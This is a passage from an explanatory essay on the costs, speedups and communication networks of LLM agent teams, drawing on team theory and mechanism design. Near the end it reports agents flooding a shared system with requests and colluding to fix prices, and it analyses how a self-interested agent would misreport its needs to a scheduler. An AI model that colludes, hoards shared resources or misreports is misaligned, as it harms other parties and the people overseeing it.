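When agents had to divide the jobs among themselves, the median speedup was 0.88, so a typical team was slower than one agent. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that larger teams sent more messages. The agents spent more rounds talking without finishing anything. They also overwrote each other's files and started jobs before the code they depended on existed. The median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 when jobs were assigned in advance. Choosing their own jobs let fast agents take over from slow ones, which cut the average agent's wait for the slowest from 2.6 seconds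 per round to 1.4, but the time saved was small compared with these losses.

Extra speed was often expensive. On the chained jobs, teams with assigned work used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent and were 1.13 times as fast, so a developer would pay nearly six times as much to finish about 12% sooner. When agents chose their own jobs, token use rose with team size but speed didn't, so adding even a second agent wasn't justified under the stopping rule.

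Machines as well as agents can limit the speed-up. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes teams of agents that run machine-learning experiments. Each experiment ran 1.52 times as fast with two graphics processors as with one, and 2.18 times as fast with four, but the agents' reasoning between experiments took just as long. By Amdahl's formula, both figures imply that about 70% of the work could run in parallel, so even unlimited processors would make the system only a little over three times as fast.

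### A team, more reasoning or a better model

A developer can spend extra money on things other than more agents. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (October 2026) tested GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on building 50 web applications. Each model built them both alone and as the leader of a team with up to five helpers working at once. Each ran at two effort levels, which control how much the model reasons. The score is the share of an application's tests that passed.

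| Model and effort | One agent | Team | Difference in score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22, 12 min | 84.9%, $3.07, 12 min | +7.3 (2.3 to 12.4) |
| Sol, maximum | 89.0%, $4.82, 38 min | 90.4%, $8.54, 28 min | +1.4 (−1.7 to 4.5) |
| Opus, medium | 91.5%, $4.08, 20 min | 91.2%, $9.10, 27 min | −0.3 (−3.2 to 2.5) |
| Opus, maximum | 89.8%, $23.77, 75 min | 93.2%, $122, 174 min | +3.4 (−1.4 to 8.3) |

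Teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only Sol's gain at medium effort was statistically significant. Opus's 3.4-point gain at maximum effort has a wide interval and could be real, but if so, each point cost about $29 per application.

Most of the extra money paid for rereading, because each helper's context holds its own copy of the specification as well as its work so far. At maximum effort, Opus's helpers read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application, compared with 55 million for a single agent.

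The two models also organised their teams differently. Sol divided the application among its helpers within minutes and let them work in parallel, which saved time at maximum effort. Opus usually planned how the parts should fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. By Amdahl's law, extra agents do little to speed up work done in waves, and Opus's teams were slower than Opus alone.

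One Sol agent at maximum reasoning effort scored 4.1 points more than the medium-effort team. It cost $1.75 more per application and took three times as long, so the team was the better choice if the developer needed the result in twelve minutes.

Using a better model was an even stronger alternative. Opus alone at medium effort scored higher than Sol alone at maximum effort, and was cheaper and faster. Sol's medium-effort team, the only team with a significant gain, scored 84.9% at about $3.08 per application. For the same price, a developer could send 65% of the applications to Opus alone and the rest to Sol alone, both at medium effort, and expect a score of about 86.6%. Vals AI ran each set-up only once, so a difference this small could be due to chance, but the team had no clear advantage over the mix of single agents.

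### Extra agents that find things out

What the extra agents do can matter more than how many there are. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with a single agent on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which agents rebuild a program they can run but whose code they can't see. All the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol. Teams scored higher than one agent but cost three to seven times as much, and most took longer.

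The leader could use its helpers for planning, writing code, checking it or all three. In this test, planning meant running the original program in many ways to learn how it behaved. Teams that used helpers only for planning gained 3.8 points per extra $100, while no other use gained more than 2.4. They matched the score of teams that used helpers at every stage, at half the cost.

The stopping rule explains this well. The score kept rising as Samway and colleagues added planners, because each planner could bring new evidence by trying inputs that no other agent had tried. Beyond four helpers, extra programmers mainly split the code into more files for the leader to combine, and extra checkers learned little new about the program. On another set of tasks, the agents received an outline of the code in advance, so there was less to discover, and the helpers that wrote code were the most useful.

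Planners didn't need to be strong models either. A Sol leader with helpers running the much cheaper Luna model got 47.5% of an all-Sol team's improvement for 13.9% of the extra cost. When Luna helpers wrote the code, the team did worse than Sol alone. A team of 17 agents designed using these lessons came within 1.4 points of a strong team of five and cost 70% less.

The points gained per dollar in this study are averages over the whole team, but the stopping rule depends on the gain from the last agent. Suppose four helpers add 12 points for $4 and eight add 14 points for $8. The eight helpers average 1.75 points per dollar, but the last four add only 0.5 points per dollar.

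An average can also mislead in other ways. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, which they call the optimum. But total tokens rose with every increase in team size, so eight agents used more than four or one. The extra tokens are justified only if eight agents produce something better or finish sooner, and tokens per agent measures neither.

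### What to do with a hundred agents

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how to group agents when money is no limit and a developer can run a hundred of them. The twelve tasks included speeding up programs for graphics processors and writing formal proofs. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. Each agent ran Qwen3.8-27B for 12 hours, and teammates shared notes on a forum without a manager.

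On 10 of the 12 tasks, ten separate teams of ten beat a hundred agents working alone. On one of the proofs, the best lone agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. Ten small teams also beat one team of a hundred by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. The team of a hundred also did worse than a team of 64 on all four.

A simple model explains most of this. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of *N* attempts is the average score plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is 1.54 for 10 attempts and 2.51 for 100. On a task called Graph Node Classification, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5:

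100 lone agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7

10 teams of ten: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1

Working together raised the average score by more than the gain from extra attempts. A single team of a hundred makes only one attempt, so it can't benefit from picking the luckiest of several. The model predicted the right winner on 9 of the 12 tasks, and its predictions were poor where many attempts failed outright or reached the maximum score.

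Adding a second agent helped more than giving one agent more time. On the same task, doubling a lone agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents that shared notes and worked for 6 hours each used the same 12 agent-hours and raised the average by 5.4 points.

All members of these teams started from one task description, but each attempt gave them new evidence from outside the team, a score that nobody had seen before. Their results therefore don't contradict the ceiling on what agents can add when they share the same evidence. When an agent posted on the forum that an idea had failed, its teammates learned something they could otherwise have found out only by trying the idea themselves.

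The method depends on that automatic scorer. Without one, someone has to choose the best of ten results, and a poor choice could lose the whole gain. The budget is in hours of agent time, not tokens. There is also little evidence against very large teams. Wang and colleagues ran only one to five teams of each size above ten, and for the two largest sizes the forum's index listed only new and unread posts, so some of the decline may come from the forum's design.

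### Where the stopping rule needs care

Independent voters are the clearest exception to the classical version of the rule, since they correct some of a model's mistakes without bringing new evidence or saving time. Sol's medium-effort team may have gained in a similar way, since all its members could work from the same specification. The value of an extra LLM agent therefore has to include better use of the evidence the team already has. The developer can't work out that value from what each agent knows, and has to measure it by running teams of different sizes on sample tasks.

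Extra agents can also make the answer worse, as they did in Wang and colleagues' teams of a hundred and in the tax problems where irrelevant messages misled the decider. The gain *A*(*n* + 1) − *A*(*n*) is then negative, so a developer shouldn't add agents just because they are cheap.

A developer who adds agents one at a time can also stop too early. Suppose a correct answer is worth $20 and depends on four facts, each in a file held by a different agent. If each agent costs $2, the first three add cost but no value, so a developer who adds an agent only when it pays for itself would never add the first. Yet all four together cost $8 and produce an answer worth $20. When evidence is useful only in combination, the developer has to compare whole teams, including ones much larger than the current one.

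## Whether the best communication network stays sparse

A developer who has settled on ten agents still has to choose among the 90 possible links between them. Many designers aim for a sparse network, because messages use tokens and many of them tell the reader nothing useful. But "sparse" can mean four different things:

- The network has few links, so most agents never write to most others.
- The agents send few messages over the links they have.
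- The agents write and read few tokens.
- The agents share little information, so each acts knowing little of what the others observed.

A team can have few communication links and still use many messages or tokens. Two agents that argue for fifty rounds use two links, one in each direction, and send a hundred messages. A message can be a single word or a hundred-page file. An agent that never writes to anyone can still use a lot of tokens on its own thinking.

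### Ten shops and one oven

Suppose the bakery has *n* shops instead of two, and every pair of shops competes for the oven with the same strength *q*. Demand at each shop is independent of demand at the others and has variance *s*². Compared with a usual day, the payoff is

2Σ*m*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − Σ*a*ᵢ² − 2*q*Σ*a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ

where the last sum runs over every pair of shops. Without messages, each manager follows local demand, and the payoff is *ns*².

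Now let manager 1 report *m*₁ to *L* of the others.

1. The listeners make room in the oven. If manager 1 bakes α*m*₁, each listener bakes less by *q*α*m*₁/(1 + (*L* − 1)*q*).
2. Manager 1 expects this and responds more strongly to local demand, with α = (1 + (*L* − 1)*q*)/[(1 − *q*)(1 + *Lq*)].
3. The payoff rises by (α − 1)*s*², which works out as *Lq*²*s*²/[(1 − *q*)(1 + *Lq*)].

At *q* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, this gain is *L*/(*L* + 2). The first listener adds 0.33, the second 0.17, the third 0.10 and the fourth 0.07. Each new listener adds less because the earlier ones have already made most of the adjustment. If a message costs 0.12 and managers report only their own demand, each should tell only two others.

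Because the shops' demands are independent, the gains from different managers' reports simply add up. If all *n* managers tell all the others, the total gain is

*n*(*n* − 1)*q*²*s*²/[(1 − *q*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*q*)]

For ten shops that is 8.18, but the 90 messages cost 10.80. There is a much cheaper way to get the same gain. When everyone knows everything, the best rule is

*a*ᵢ = [*m*ᵢ − *qT*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*q*)]/(1 − *q*)

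where *T* is the total of all the *m*ᵢ. A manager needs only the local figure and the total, so nine managers can report to the tenth, who adds up the figures and sends back the total. Those 18 messages cost 2.16 and lead to exactly the same baking as the 90.

| Shops | Gain from full information | Cost if every manager tells every other | Net | Cost if one manager returns the total | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
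| 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 2.40 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 2.37 |
| 10 | 8.18 | 10.80 | −2.62 | 2.16 | 6.02 |
| 20 | 18.10 | 45.60 | −27.50 | 4.56 | 13.54 |

With eight or more shops, linking every pair costs more than it gains. Using one manager as a hub remains worthwhile at any size, because each new shop adds only two messages.

The managers could also pass a running total round a circle. After nine messages the tenth manager has the full total, and nine more messages carry it to everyone else. Here are five arrangements for ten shops:

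| Arrangement | Links | Messages | Figures sent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every manager tells every other | 90 | 90 | 90 | 8.18 |
| Each manager tells two others | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.00 |
| One manager returns the total | 18 | 18 | 18 | 8.18 |
| One manager returns the full list | 18 | 18 | 99 | 8.18 |
| A running total goes round a circle | 10 | 18 | 18 | 8.18 |

If each manager tells two others, the team uses more links than with a hub but gains much less. If the hub sends everyone the full list of ten figures instead of the total, the team uses no more links or messages, but it transmits more figures than if everyone told everyone else. The circle has the fewest links and is the slowest, since each manager has to wait for the previous one.

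The hub works so well because one number contains everything a manager needs to know about the other nine shops. If some pairs of shops competed for the oven more than others, each manager would need a differently weighted total. The hub could still send each manager one figure, but it would need all the weights. A coordinator of LLM agents rarely has advance information on which parts of one agent's findings matter to another.

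### When one agent can't read every report

A hub also has to read everything the other agents send. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) works out the limit this sets for LLM agents. If the hub's context window holds *W* tokens and each report has *m* tokens, the hub can read at most *W*/*m* reports. A hub with a 200,000-token window can therefore read 4,000-token reports from at most 50 agents. A developer with more money can have each of those agents do more work, but adding more agents wouldn't help.

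A tree avoids this limit because each coordinator reads only the reports from the level below. With the same window, one agent at the top could read reports from 50 coordinators, each of which reads reports from 50 of 2,500 workers. A tree uses no more links than a hub. In the bakery, if no manager could read more than three reports, one could sit at the top with three below and two more under each of those. These ten managers would send nine reports up and nine totals down, at the same cost of 2.16 but with a longer delay.

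The bakery's tree loses no information because adding subtotals gives the exact total. Reports in words can lose information at each level, and *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* finds that a deep tree is useful only above a threshold. A simple case shows where such a threshold comes from. Suppose the workers answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60% of the time. Each coordinator reads three reports and passes up the majority answer, but sometimes passes up the opposite answer by mistake.

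- With mistakes 5% of the time, the answer is right 73% of the time after three levels. More levels bring it closer to a ceiling of 94%.
- With mistakes 20% of the time, the answer is right only 57% of the time after three levels, and more levels bring it closer to a coin toss.

When answers are only slightly better than chance, taking a majority of three multiplies their lead over 50% by 1.5. A coordinator that makes mistakes at rate ε multiplies that lead by 1 − 2ε. The tree improves on such answers only if 1.5(1 − 2ε) is more than 1, so coordinators must make mistakes less than one time in six. If the reports share errors, the majority helps less and the coordinators must be even more reliable.

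### Removing links from working teams

In *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, Gou and Liu (2026) give the usual argument for cutting links. If *n* agents all read each other, they exchange *n*(*n* − 1) messages a round, but only *nk* if each reads *k* others. With six agents and *k* = 2, that is 12 messages instead of 30.

This calculation takes the length of a message as given and treats reading and writing alike. In an ordinary debate, each of six agents writes one answer per round and the other five read it. In Gou and Liu's system, an agent writes a separate critique for each link after reading the receiver's answer, so the six agents write 12 critiques a round as well as their own revised answers. They read less than debaters do but may well write more, and writing costs more than reading.

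Other researchers started with a working team and measured what happened when they removed parts of it. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, used networks from several existing programs, including G-Designer, which generates a network for each question. Their method has three steps:

1. Block one link, run the team five times, and compare its results with five runs of the full network. A link scores highly if blocking it lowers accuracy or, with a smaller weight, makes the answers less consistent.
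2. Rank the links by this score and keep the best ones, along with the agents they connect.
3. Train a small neural network on 40 questions from each test to predict which links and agents to keep, so that new questions need no trial runs.

They tried different amounts of pruning with the small model Qwen3-8B on six sets of mathematics, knowledge and programming questions. The teams had about four or five agents, so removing "20%" meant removing one agent and "40%" meant removing two.

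| Links removed | Agents removed | Average accuracy | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 89.6% | |
| 25% | None | 90.1% | −1.7% |
| 50% | None | 89.8% | −2.2% |
| 75% | None | 90.1% | −5.3% |
| 25% | 20% | 90.7% | −25.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 89.0% | −23.3% |
| 25% | 40% | 88.7% | −42.6% |

Removing three quarters of the links saved only about 5% of the tokens, because every agent still read the question and wrote its own answer. Removing one agent saved about a quarter of the tokens, which is roughly that agent's share of the work. Heavier pruning reduced accuracy, especially in programming, where it fell from 88.4% to 81.9% when two agents were removed.

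The 1.1-point gain from modest pruning is small. On the programming test, a 2.3-point gain means solving about three more problems out of 124. The token savings are more dependable. Li, He and colleagues applied the same modest pruning to networks from four different programs, and token use fell in all 24 combinations of program and test. Accuracy rose in 16 of them, stayed the same in one and fell in seven. The choice of links also mattered, since removing links at random usually lowered accuracy.

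Two of their examples show how hard it is to tell why pruning helped or hurt. One asks how many apps Dave deleted from his phone if he started with 59 files and 15 apps and ended with 30 files and 12 apps. In the full team, one agent mistook the 59 files for apps and got 47. Two others followed it, and together they outvoted the only agent with the right answer, 3. After pruning removed one of the two followers, the team answered correctly. But the agent that made the original mistake was still there, and it got the answer right on the second run, even though it had read only the question both times.

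In the other example, the question asked which worker uses a "paddy wagon", a slang term for a police van. Pruning removed an agent whose notes connected the term with the police. The agent that had previously read those notes then chose "rice farmer", as did another agent, and this became the final answer. Here the missing link is a more likely cause of the error, because it had carried information that the receiving agent failed to work out alone.

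Testing links one at a time can also miss useful links. If two agents pass on the same fact, blocking either link changes nothing, so both look useless, but removing both loses the fact. Person-by-person optimal rules have the same problem, because they are also checked one at a time. Li, He and colleagues didn't test combinations of links because the number of combinations grows too fast.

Rewarding small networks during training can also save tokens. Suwannapichat, Changaival and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Guided Autoregressive Graph Generation for Efficient Multi-Agent Communication Topology Design*, trained a network generator with a reward of 0.6 for a correct answer, up to 0.3 for using few agents and up to 0.1 for using few links. Token use fell from 3,815 per question with the generator they started from to 3,032, a drop of 20.5%, while accuracy stayed at about 88%. Some of the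 saving probably came from smaller teams, as in the pruning study, because the reward gave three times as much weight to using few agents as to using few links.

One call to the same model used 247 tokens and was right 82% of the time. The team scored six points higher but used twelve times as many tokens. Suwannapichat and colleagues had switched off the model's thinking, so the single model could not use a similar token budget.

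### Agents that choose when to talk

In the bakery, the best managers report only on unusual days. A network that stays the same throughout a task can't do this, but agents that choose their links in every round can. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Q-Mix*, let each agent choose one of six actions per round:

- work alone
- send its answer to everyone
- send a query to one other agent
- collect everyone's answers
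- pass its work to the next agent for checking
- exchange views with one partner

These choices form the round's network, which can have anywhere from no links to all possible links. The reward is a multiple of accuracy minus a token penalty that stops rising at 10,000 tokens. This is close to team theory's net value, with weights that Jiang and colleagues set separately for each kind of task.

During training, the system learns a score for each agent's possible actions and combines the scores into a prediction for the team. The team's prediction can never fall when one agent's score rises, so if each agent picks its own highest-scoring action, the combination has the highest prediction for the team. This constraint also means that, within one round, the scores can't represent a case where an agent's best action depends on what another is about to do. The restaurant partners faced such a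 case, since buying fish was worthwhile only if the cook listed it. Sending a message can be another, because it is useful only if somebody acts on it.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Who Talks to Whom*, developed a related system, ACTS, in which agents also choose partners according to their roles and the progress of the discussion. They compared it with Agent Q-Mix and others, using three agents and a final decision maker. HotpotQA asks questions that require linking facts from several passages, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard exam questions. These are the results with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI:

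| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA tokens per question | Humanity's Last Exam accuracy | Humanity's Last Exam tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 20.0% | 5,800 | 42.4% | 4,500 |
| Debate | 21.4% | 14,100 | 42.8% | 12,300 |
| Agent Q-Mix | 40.0% | 8,700 | 38.4% | 7,900 |
| ACTS | 46.7% | 7,100 | 43.2% | 6,400 |

Both learned systems used far fewer tokens than debate. On HotpotQA they also at least doubled the accuracy of a single call. On Humanity's Last Exam, ACTS used 42% more tokens than a single call and answered two more of the 250 questions correctly. Agent Q-Mix did worse than a single call. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ACTS's agents learned to stay quiet more often where talking achieved little, switching themselves off in 4% of rounds on HotpotQA and 21% on Humanity's Last Exam.

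Li, Yu and colleagues conclude that communication helps only when agents contribute complementary evidence. Their test can't establish this because they count a task as having such evidence if the best team beat a single call by more than two questions, so communication helps on those tasks by definition. They also apply the rule inconsistently, listing the programming test HumanEval as having no gain although accuracy there rose from 89.6% to 100%. All three agents received the same passages, so they contributed different ways of using the same evidence. The results do support the narrower finding that a system can use its scores to learn which kinds of task its agents should communicate on.

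### When fewer links mean more tokens

Removing links from a network does not necessarily save money, because teams may then use more tokens. *Codebook Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested each team on 50 questions from each of several tests, using a fully connected network, a chain, a star and three random networks. Networks with fewer links tended to use more tokens (the correlation was about −0.4). The chain used the most tokens on every mathematics test, although no connected network has fewer links. On one of those tests, it used 2.9 times as many tokens as the fully connected network.

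Yu and colleagues explain that agents write more when they hear less from others. An agent that sees three worked solutions can confirm one in a few lines, while an agent that sees none has to work out the answer itself. Suppose four agents each read three 200-token answers and write 200 tokens, for a total of 3,200. If each instead reads one 200-token answer and has to write 700 tokens, the total rises to 3,600, even though the network has only a third as many links. If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, the sparse team costs 2.3 times as much as the fully connected one.

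A designer that counts links can therefore make a team more expensive. Many earlier systems rank possible networks with a neural network that scores their likely accuracy and their number of links. When all the agents have the same description, Yu and colleagues show, this ranking network can't tell one pattern of links from another, and only the link count is left to decide. They gave three methods the same short list of networks to choose from:

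| How the system chose a network | GSM8K tokens per question | HumanEval tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| By the usual ranking, with a link count | 1,711 | 918 |
| At random | 1,249 | 750 |
| By predicted tokens, learned from measurements | 927 | 546 |

Accuracy differed by at most 1.5 points. Choosing by link count was worse than choosing at random.

Yu and colleagues also found that elaborate design added little accuracy. In seven set-ups, the best of three simple networks (fully connected, chain or star) came within 1.4 points of every program-generated network. Of the three, the fully connected network was best on a set of hard mathematics problems, the star on programming and the chain on general knowledge, and a wrong choice could lower accuracy by up to 4.3 points. A developer could get most of the benefit by trying all three on sample tasks and counting the tokens.

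They also report about six patterns among the networks that solved their tasks, regardless of how many patterns the system could store. This is less informative than it sounds because the system learned from only six networks.

The negative correlation comes from the same six networks, and a correlation of −0.4 means link count accounts for only about 16% of the variation in tokens. In the pruning study the direction was the opposite, with token use falling slightly when links were removed. In both studies, the number of links is a poor predictor of token use.

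These tests also share some limitations. The main ones in *Codebook Agent* used three or four mostly identical agents running GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model far weaker than current ones. Yu and colleagues ran each set-up once, and in a test of 200 questions, 1.4 points is about three answers. Most importantly, all the agents received the same question and so had the same evidence, which means a missing link couldn't deprive any of them of a fact. Such tests are bound to make the choice of network look less important than it may be when the evidence is divided among the agents.

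### When sparse links should be enough

The case for few links is strongest when the agents' work hardly interacts. In the ten-shop example with *q* = 0.1, one listener is worth only 0.01, and getting the total from a hub gains 0.53 but costs 2.16, so the managers should not communicate. When agents interact strongly within small groups but weakly between them, the groups need few links to one another. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) build networks this way in *GoAgent*. A program chooses groups of roles, such as a code reviewer, a syntax checker and a logic checker, each with a fixed pattern of links inside it, and then decides which groups to connect. They report 93.8% accuracy on six tests and about 17% fewer tokens.

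Few links should also be enough when all the agents have the same evidence. Voting needs no links between agents, and debate has rarely beaten it by much.

Strong interaction requires widely shared information. At *q* = 0.9, managers who can report only their own demand should each tell eight of the nine others, and full information is worth 80.1. A hub can still provide that information for 2.16 if the managers need only a total. If they need details that no short summary contains, as two programmers editing the same function may, they have to write to each other directly or read the same record.

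When the evidence is divided, each fact has to reach an agent that can use it. If only one agent decides and it can read every report, nine links are enough for a team of ten. If every agent acts on its own part of the task, a network with few links has to relay facts through more agents. Suppose each handoff loses one fact in ten. A direct message then delivers 90% of the facts, a message through a hub delivers 81%, and a message that goes up two levels of a tree and down two delivers 66%. Narrow questions can also lose facts. In TeamGym's comparison of communication structures, a coordinator that asked them often missed information its agents had.

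A sparse network saves the least money when reading is cheap. Suppose that in the ten-shop example, writing accounts for 0.10 of a message's cost of 0.12 and reading for 0.02. If each manager writes one notice for all the others to read, instead of a separate message to each, full sharing costs 2.80 rather than 10.80. A hub that posts the total for everyone costs 1.36. When agents share a cached history, reading a token can cost one two-hundredth as much as writing it. Full sharing then costs 1.05 and the hub 1.01. Full sharing is only 4% more expensive, and it doesn't depend on one agent to summarise correctly.

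A link can do harm even when reading its messages takes few tokens. On TeamGym's tax problems, irrelevant messages misled the decider, and they would have done the same damage if reading them had taken no tokens.

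## When the agents do not share one objective

The agents in every team discussed so far shared one objective. A message could waste tokens or confuse its reader, but no agent had a reason to send a false one. Agents may have a reason to do so if they work for different people, or if their developer judges each one only by its own part of the job.

### Two results that no longer hold

Garicano and Prat name two results that hold for teams but not for games in general. Better information can't lower a team's best payoff, and no member can gain by departing from the team's best plan.

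Information can hurt agents who have different objectives. Suppose two bakeries have different owners and each has an old oven. One of the ovens will break down next month and cost £1,000 to repair, and each is equally likely to fail. An owner who has to pay the whole bill will also lose £600 of trade while raising the money. If neither owner knows which oven will fail, both gain by agreeing to split the bill, because each then pays £500 instead of facing an even chance of losing £1,600. But if an engineer first tells them which oven will fail, the owner of the working oven refuses to share. Before the report, each owner's expected loss is therefore £800 rather than £500. If the owners were a team, the one with the working oven would still pay half, so the report would do no harm.

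The other result fails because a stable arrangement can now be bad for everyone. The restaurant partners who never bought fish and never listed it were also stuck, but they could escape by talking because both wanted the better plan. When agents have separate goals, each may gain by breaking the better plan even after everyone has agreed to it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They wrote programs that asked for access 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. An agent that asks more often than the others gets more of its jobs through, so none has a reason to slow down first.

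### How messages get vaguer

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it, when the two want somewhat different actions. Sending a message has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, and the receiver can't check whether the message is true.

Suppose a user's agent knows how many hours of computing its job needs, and every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A scheduler aims to grant exactly that many hours, but the agent's target is 10 hours higher, to leave a reserve. The loss for each is the squared difference between the grant and its own target.

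The agent can't simply report the number. If the scheduler believed the report, an agent that needed 40 hours would report 50. A scheduler that expected this would subtract 10, and the agent would then report 60.

The agent can report honestly if the report is rougher, though. Suppose it writes "small" if the job needs less than 30 hours and "large" if it needs more, and the scheduler grants the middle of the reported range, either 15 or 65 hours. An agent that needs exactly 30 hours wants 40, which is 25 away from both grants, so it doesn't mind which it gets. An agent that needs less prefers 15 and one that needs more prefers 65, so neither gains by misreporting.

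Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender always ends up reporting, in effect, only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected some steps of the proof and confirmed the theorem. In the computing example, if the agent wants *b* extra hours, *N* intervals are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 100. Each interval is 4*b* hours wider than the one below it. The last column shows the square root of the scheduler's average squared error:

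| Extra hours the agent wants | Most intervals possible | Scheduler's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact reports | 0 hours |
| 1 | 7 | 5.7 hours |
| 5 | 3 | 12.6 hours |
| 10 | 2 | 17.6 hours |
| 25 or more | 1 (the message says nothing) | 28.9 hours |

A larger token budget wouldn't help. The agent could write the exact number in one or two tokens, but the scheduler would have no reason to believe it.

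The agent also loses from this. When its objective favors 10 extra hours, its average loss is 408, compared with 100 if it could commit to telling the truth. It should therefore benefit from a way to prove its claims.

The table shows the most detailed messages possible. There is always a worse possible outcome, in which the scheduler ignores everything the agent writes. Crawford and Sobel found that, under some further conditions, the most detailed messages are best for both sides on average, and the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences move closer.

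LLM agents may not behave like this sender. A model whose training has made it truthful may report 40 hours even though its user would gain from a report of 50. The scheduler should then accept the number, but it has to know whether the agent is truthful.

### Paying for honest reports

Groves looked for payments that would make a manager who cares only about his own income behave like a member of a team. Suppose a firm has one spare machine, which would earn £300 in the first division or £500 in the second. Only the managers know these figures, and the head gives the machine to whichever division reports more. If the first manager cares only about his own division's profit, he reports £600, gets the machine and costs the firm £200.

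Under Groves's rule, a manager receives his own division's profit, plus the profit that the head expects the other divisions to make given all the reports, minus a fixed charge. The first manager's choice then looks like this:

| First manager's report | Who gets the machine | Own profit | Payment from the head | Total before the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £300 (the truth) | Second division | £0 | £500 | £500 |
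| £600 | First division | £300 | £0 | £300 |

He now gains from whatever raises the firm's total profit, so he tells the truth.

Groves compared this rule with two familiar ones. A firm can pay a wage only to managers who made the right decision, but the head has to know what the right decision was. Giving every manager a share of total profit also works, and the head needs to know only the total, but one manager's bad decision cuts everyone's pay. Under Groves's rule, a manager's pay depends on the others' reports but not on what they do afterwards.

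The rule requires that the divisions affect one another only through the head's decision, and that knowing the conditions in one division does not help predict those in another. Each manager must also act alone. If the second manager reported £900 instead of £500, the first manager's payment would rise by £400 at no cost to the second, and the two could split the gain.

LLM agents may well collude in this way. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game where all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still colluded when Anthropic removed all direct channels, using the public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny.

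A payment can influence an LLM agent only through the agent's instructions or training, as in the DALA auction. A developer who controls all the agents can simply reward each one for the team's result. Groves's rule is more useful when the agents belong to different owners, who pay real bills and choose what to tell their agents.

### Sharing what a team produces

Groves's managers find it as easy to send a true report as a false one. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) considered team members whose work takes effort. Nobody else can observe that effort, only what the team produces as a whole.

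Suppose two consultants write a report together. Each hour that either one works adds £20 to the client's fee, and working *e* hours costs a consultant the equivalent of *e*² pounds in effort. Together they do best if each works 10 hours. The fee is then £400 and their effort costs £200, which leaves £200. But if they split the fee equally, each gets only £10 from an extra hour of their own work, so each stops after 5 hours. The fee is then £200 and their effort costs £50, which leaves £150.

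No other way of dividing the fee solves the problem. As Border explains in *Moral hazard in teams*, members work the right amount only if they receive a full extra pound for each extra pound of output, and two members can't both receive the whole of the same pound. Border notes that this argument covers only rules without sudden jumps, and that ruling out the others takes a longer proof.

Holmström's solution is to bring in an outsider who, for example, pays each consultant £200 if the fee reaches £400 and otherwise keeps the whole fee. Each consultant then works 10 hours, because stopping earlier would mean earning nothing. The consultants couldn't run this scheme themselves, because after a shortfall they would rather split the fee than throw it away.

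In Groves's setting, even a 1% share of profit makes an honest report worthwhile because the manager loses nothing by being honest, but a share that small wouldn't persuade anybody to work an extra hour.

An LLM agent doesn't get tired, but somebody pays for its tokens. Suppose four users' agents work on a shared program, and a test that costs $3 would save each user $1. The test would save the group $4 but save the user who pays for it only $1, so if each agent looks after only its own user's money, none of them will run it.

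### When biased managers should still decide

If a neutral head office makes decisions in place of biased local managers, it still has to rely on what those managers tell it. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) works out whether it is better for head office or the managers to decide.

Suppose a bakery's two shops sell the same cake. Each shop earns most with a recipe that suits local taste, but both lose money if their recipes differ. In the version of the model that Garicano and Prat give, the profit of shop *i* is

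*K*ᵢ − (*d*ᵢ − θᵢ)² − δ(*d*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ)²

where *d*ᵢ is the shop's recipe, θᵢ is local taste, and δ measures how important it is for the recipes to match. Each manager knows only local taste and gives a weight λ to their own shop's profit and 1 − λ to the other's. If λ were 50%, they would be a team.

Head office would choose a compromise between the two tastes. A biased manager wants the compromise to be closer to their own customers' taste, and so has a reason to exaggerate. With λ = 80% and δ = 1, the manager would like head office to believe that local taste differs from normal by a third more than it does. As in the computing example, head office can then believe only rough messages.

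The table assumes that taste has a variance of 1, that every value in its range is equally likely, and that messages are as detailed as they can be. "News lost" is the share of the variance in local taste that the message does not convey.

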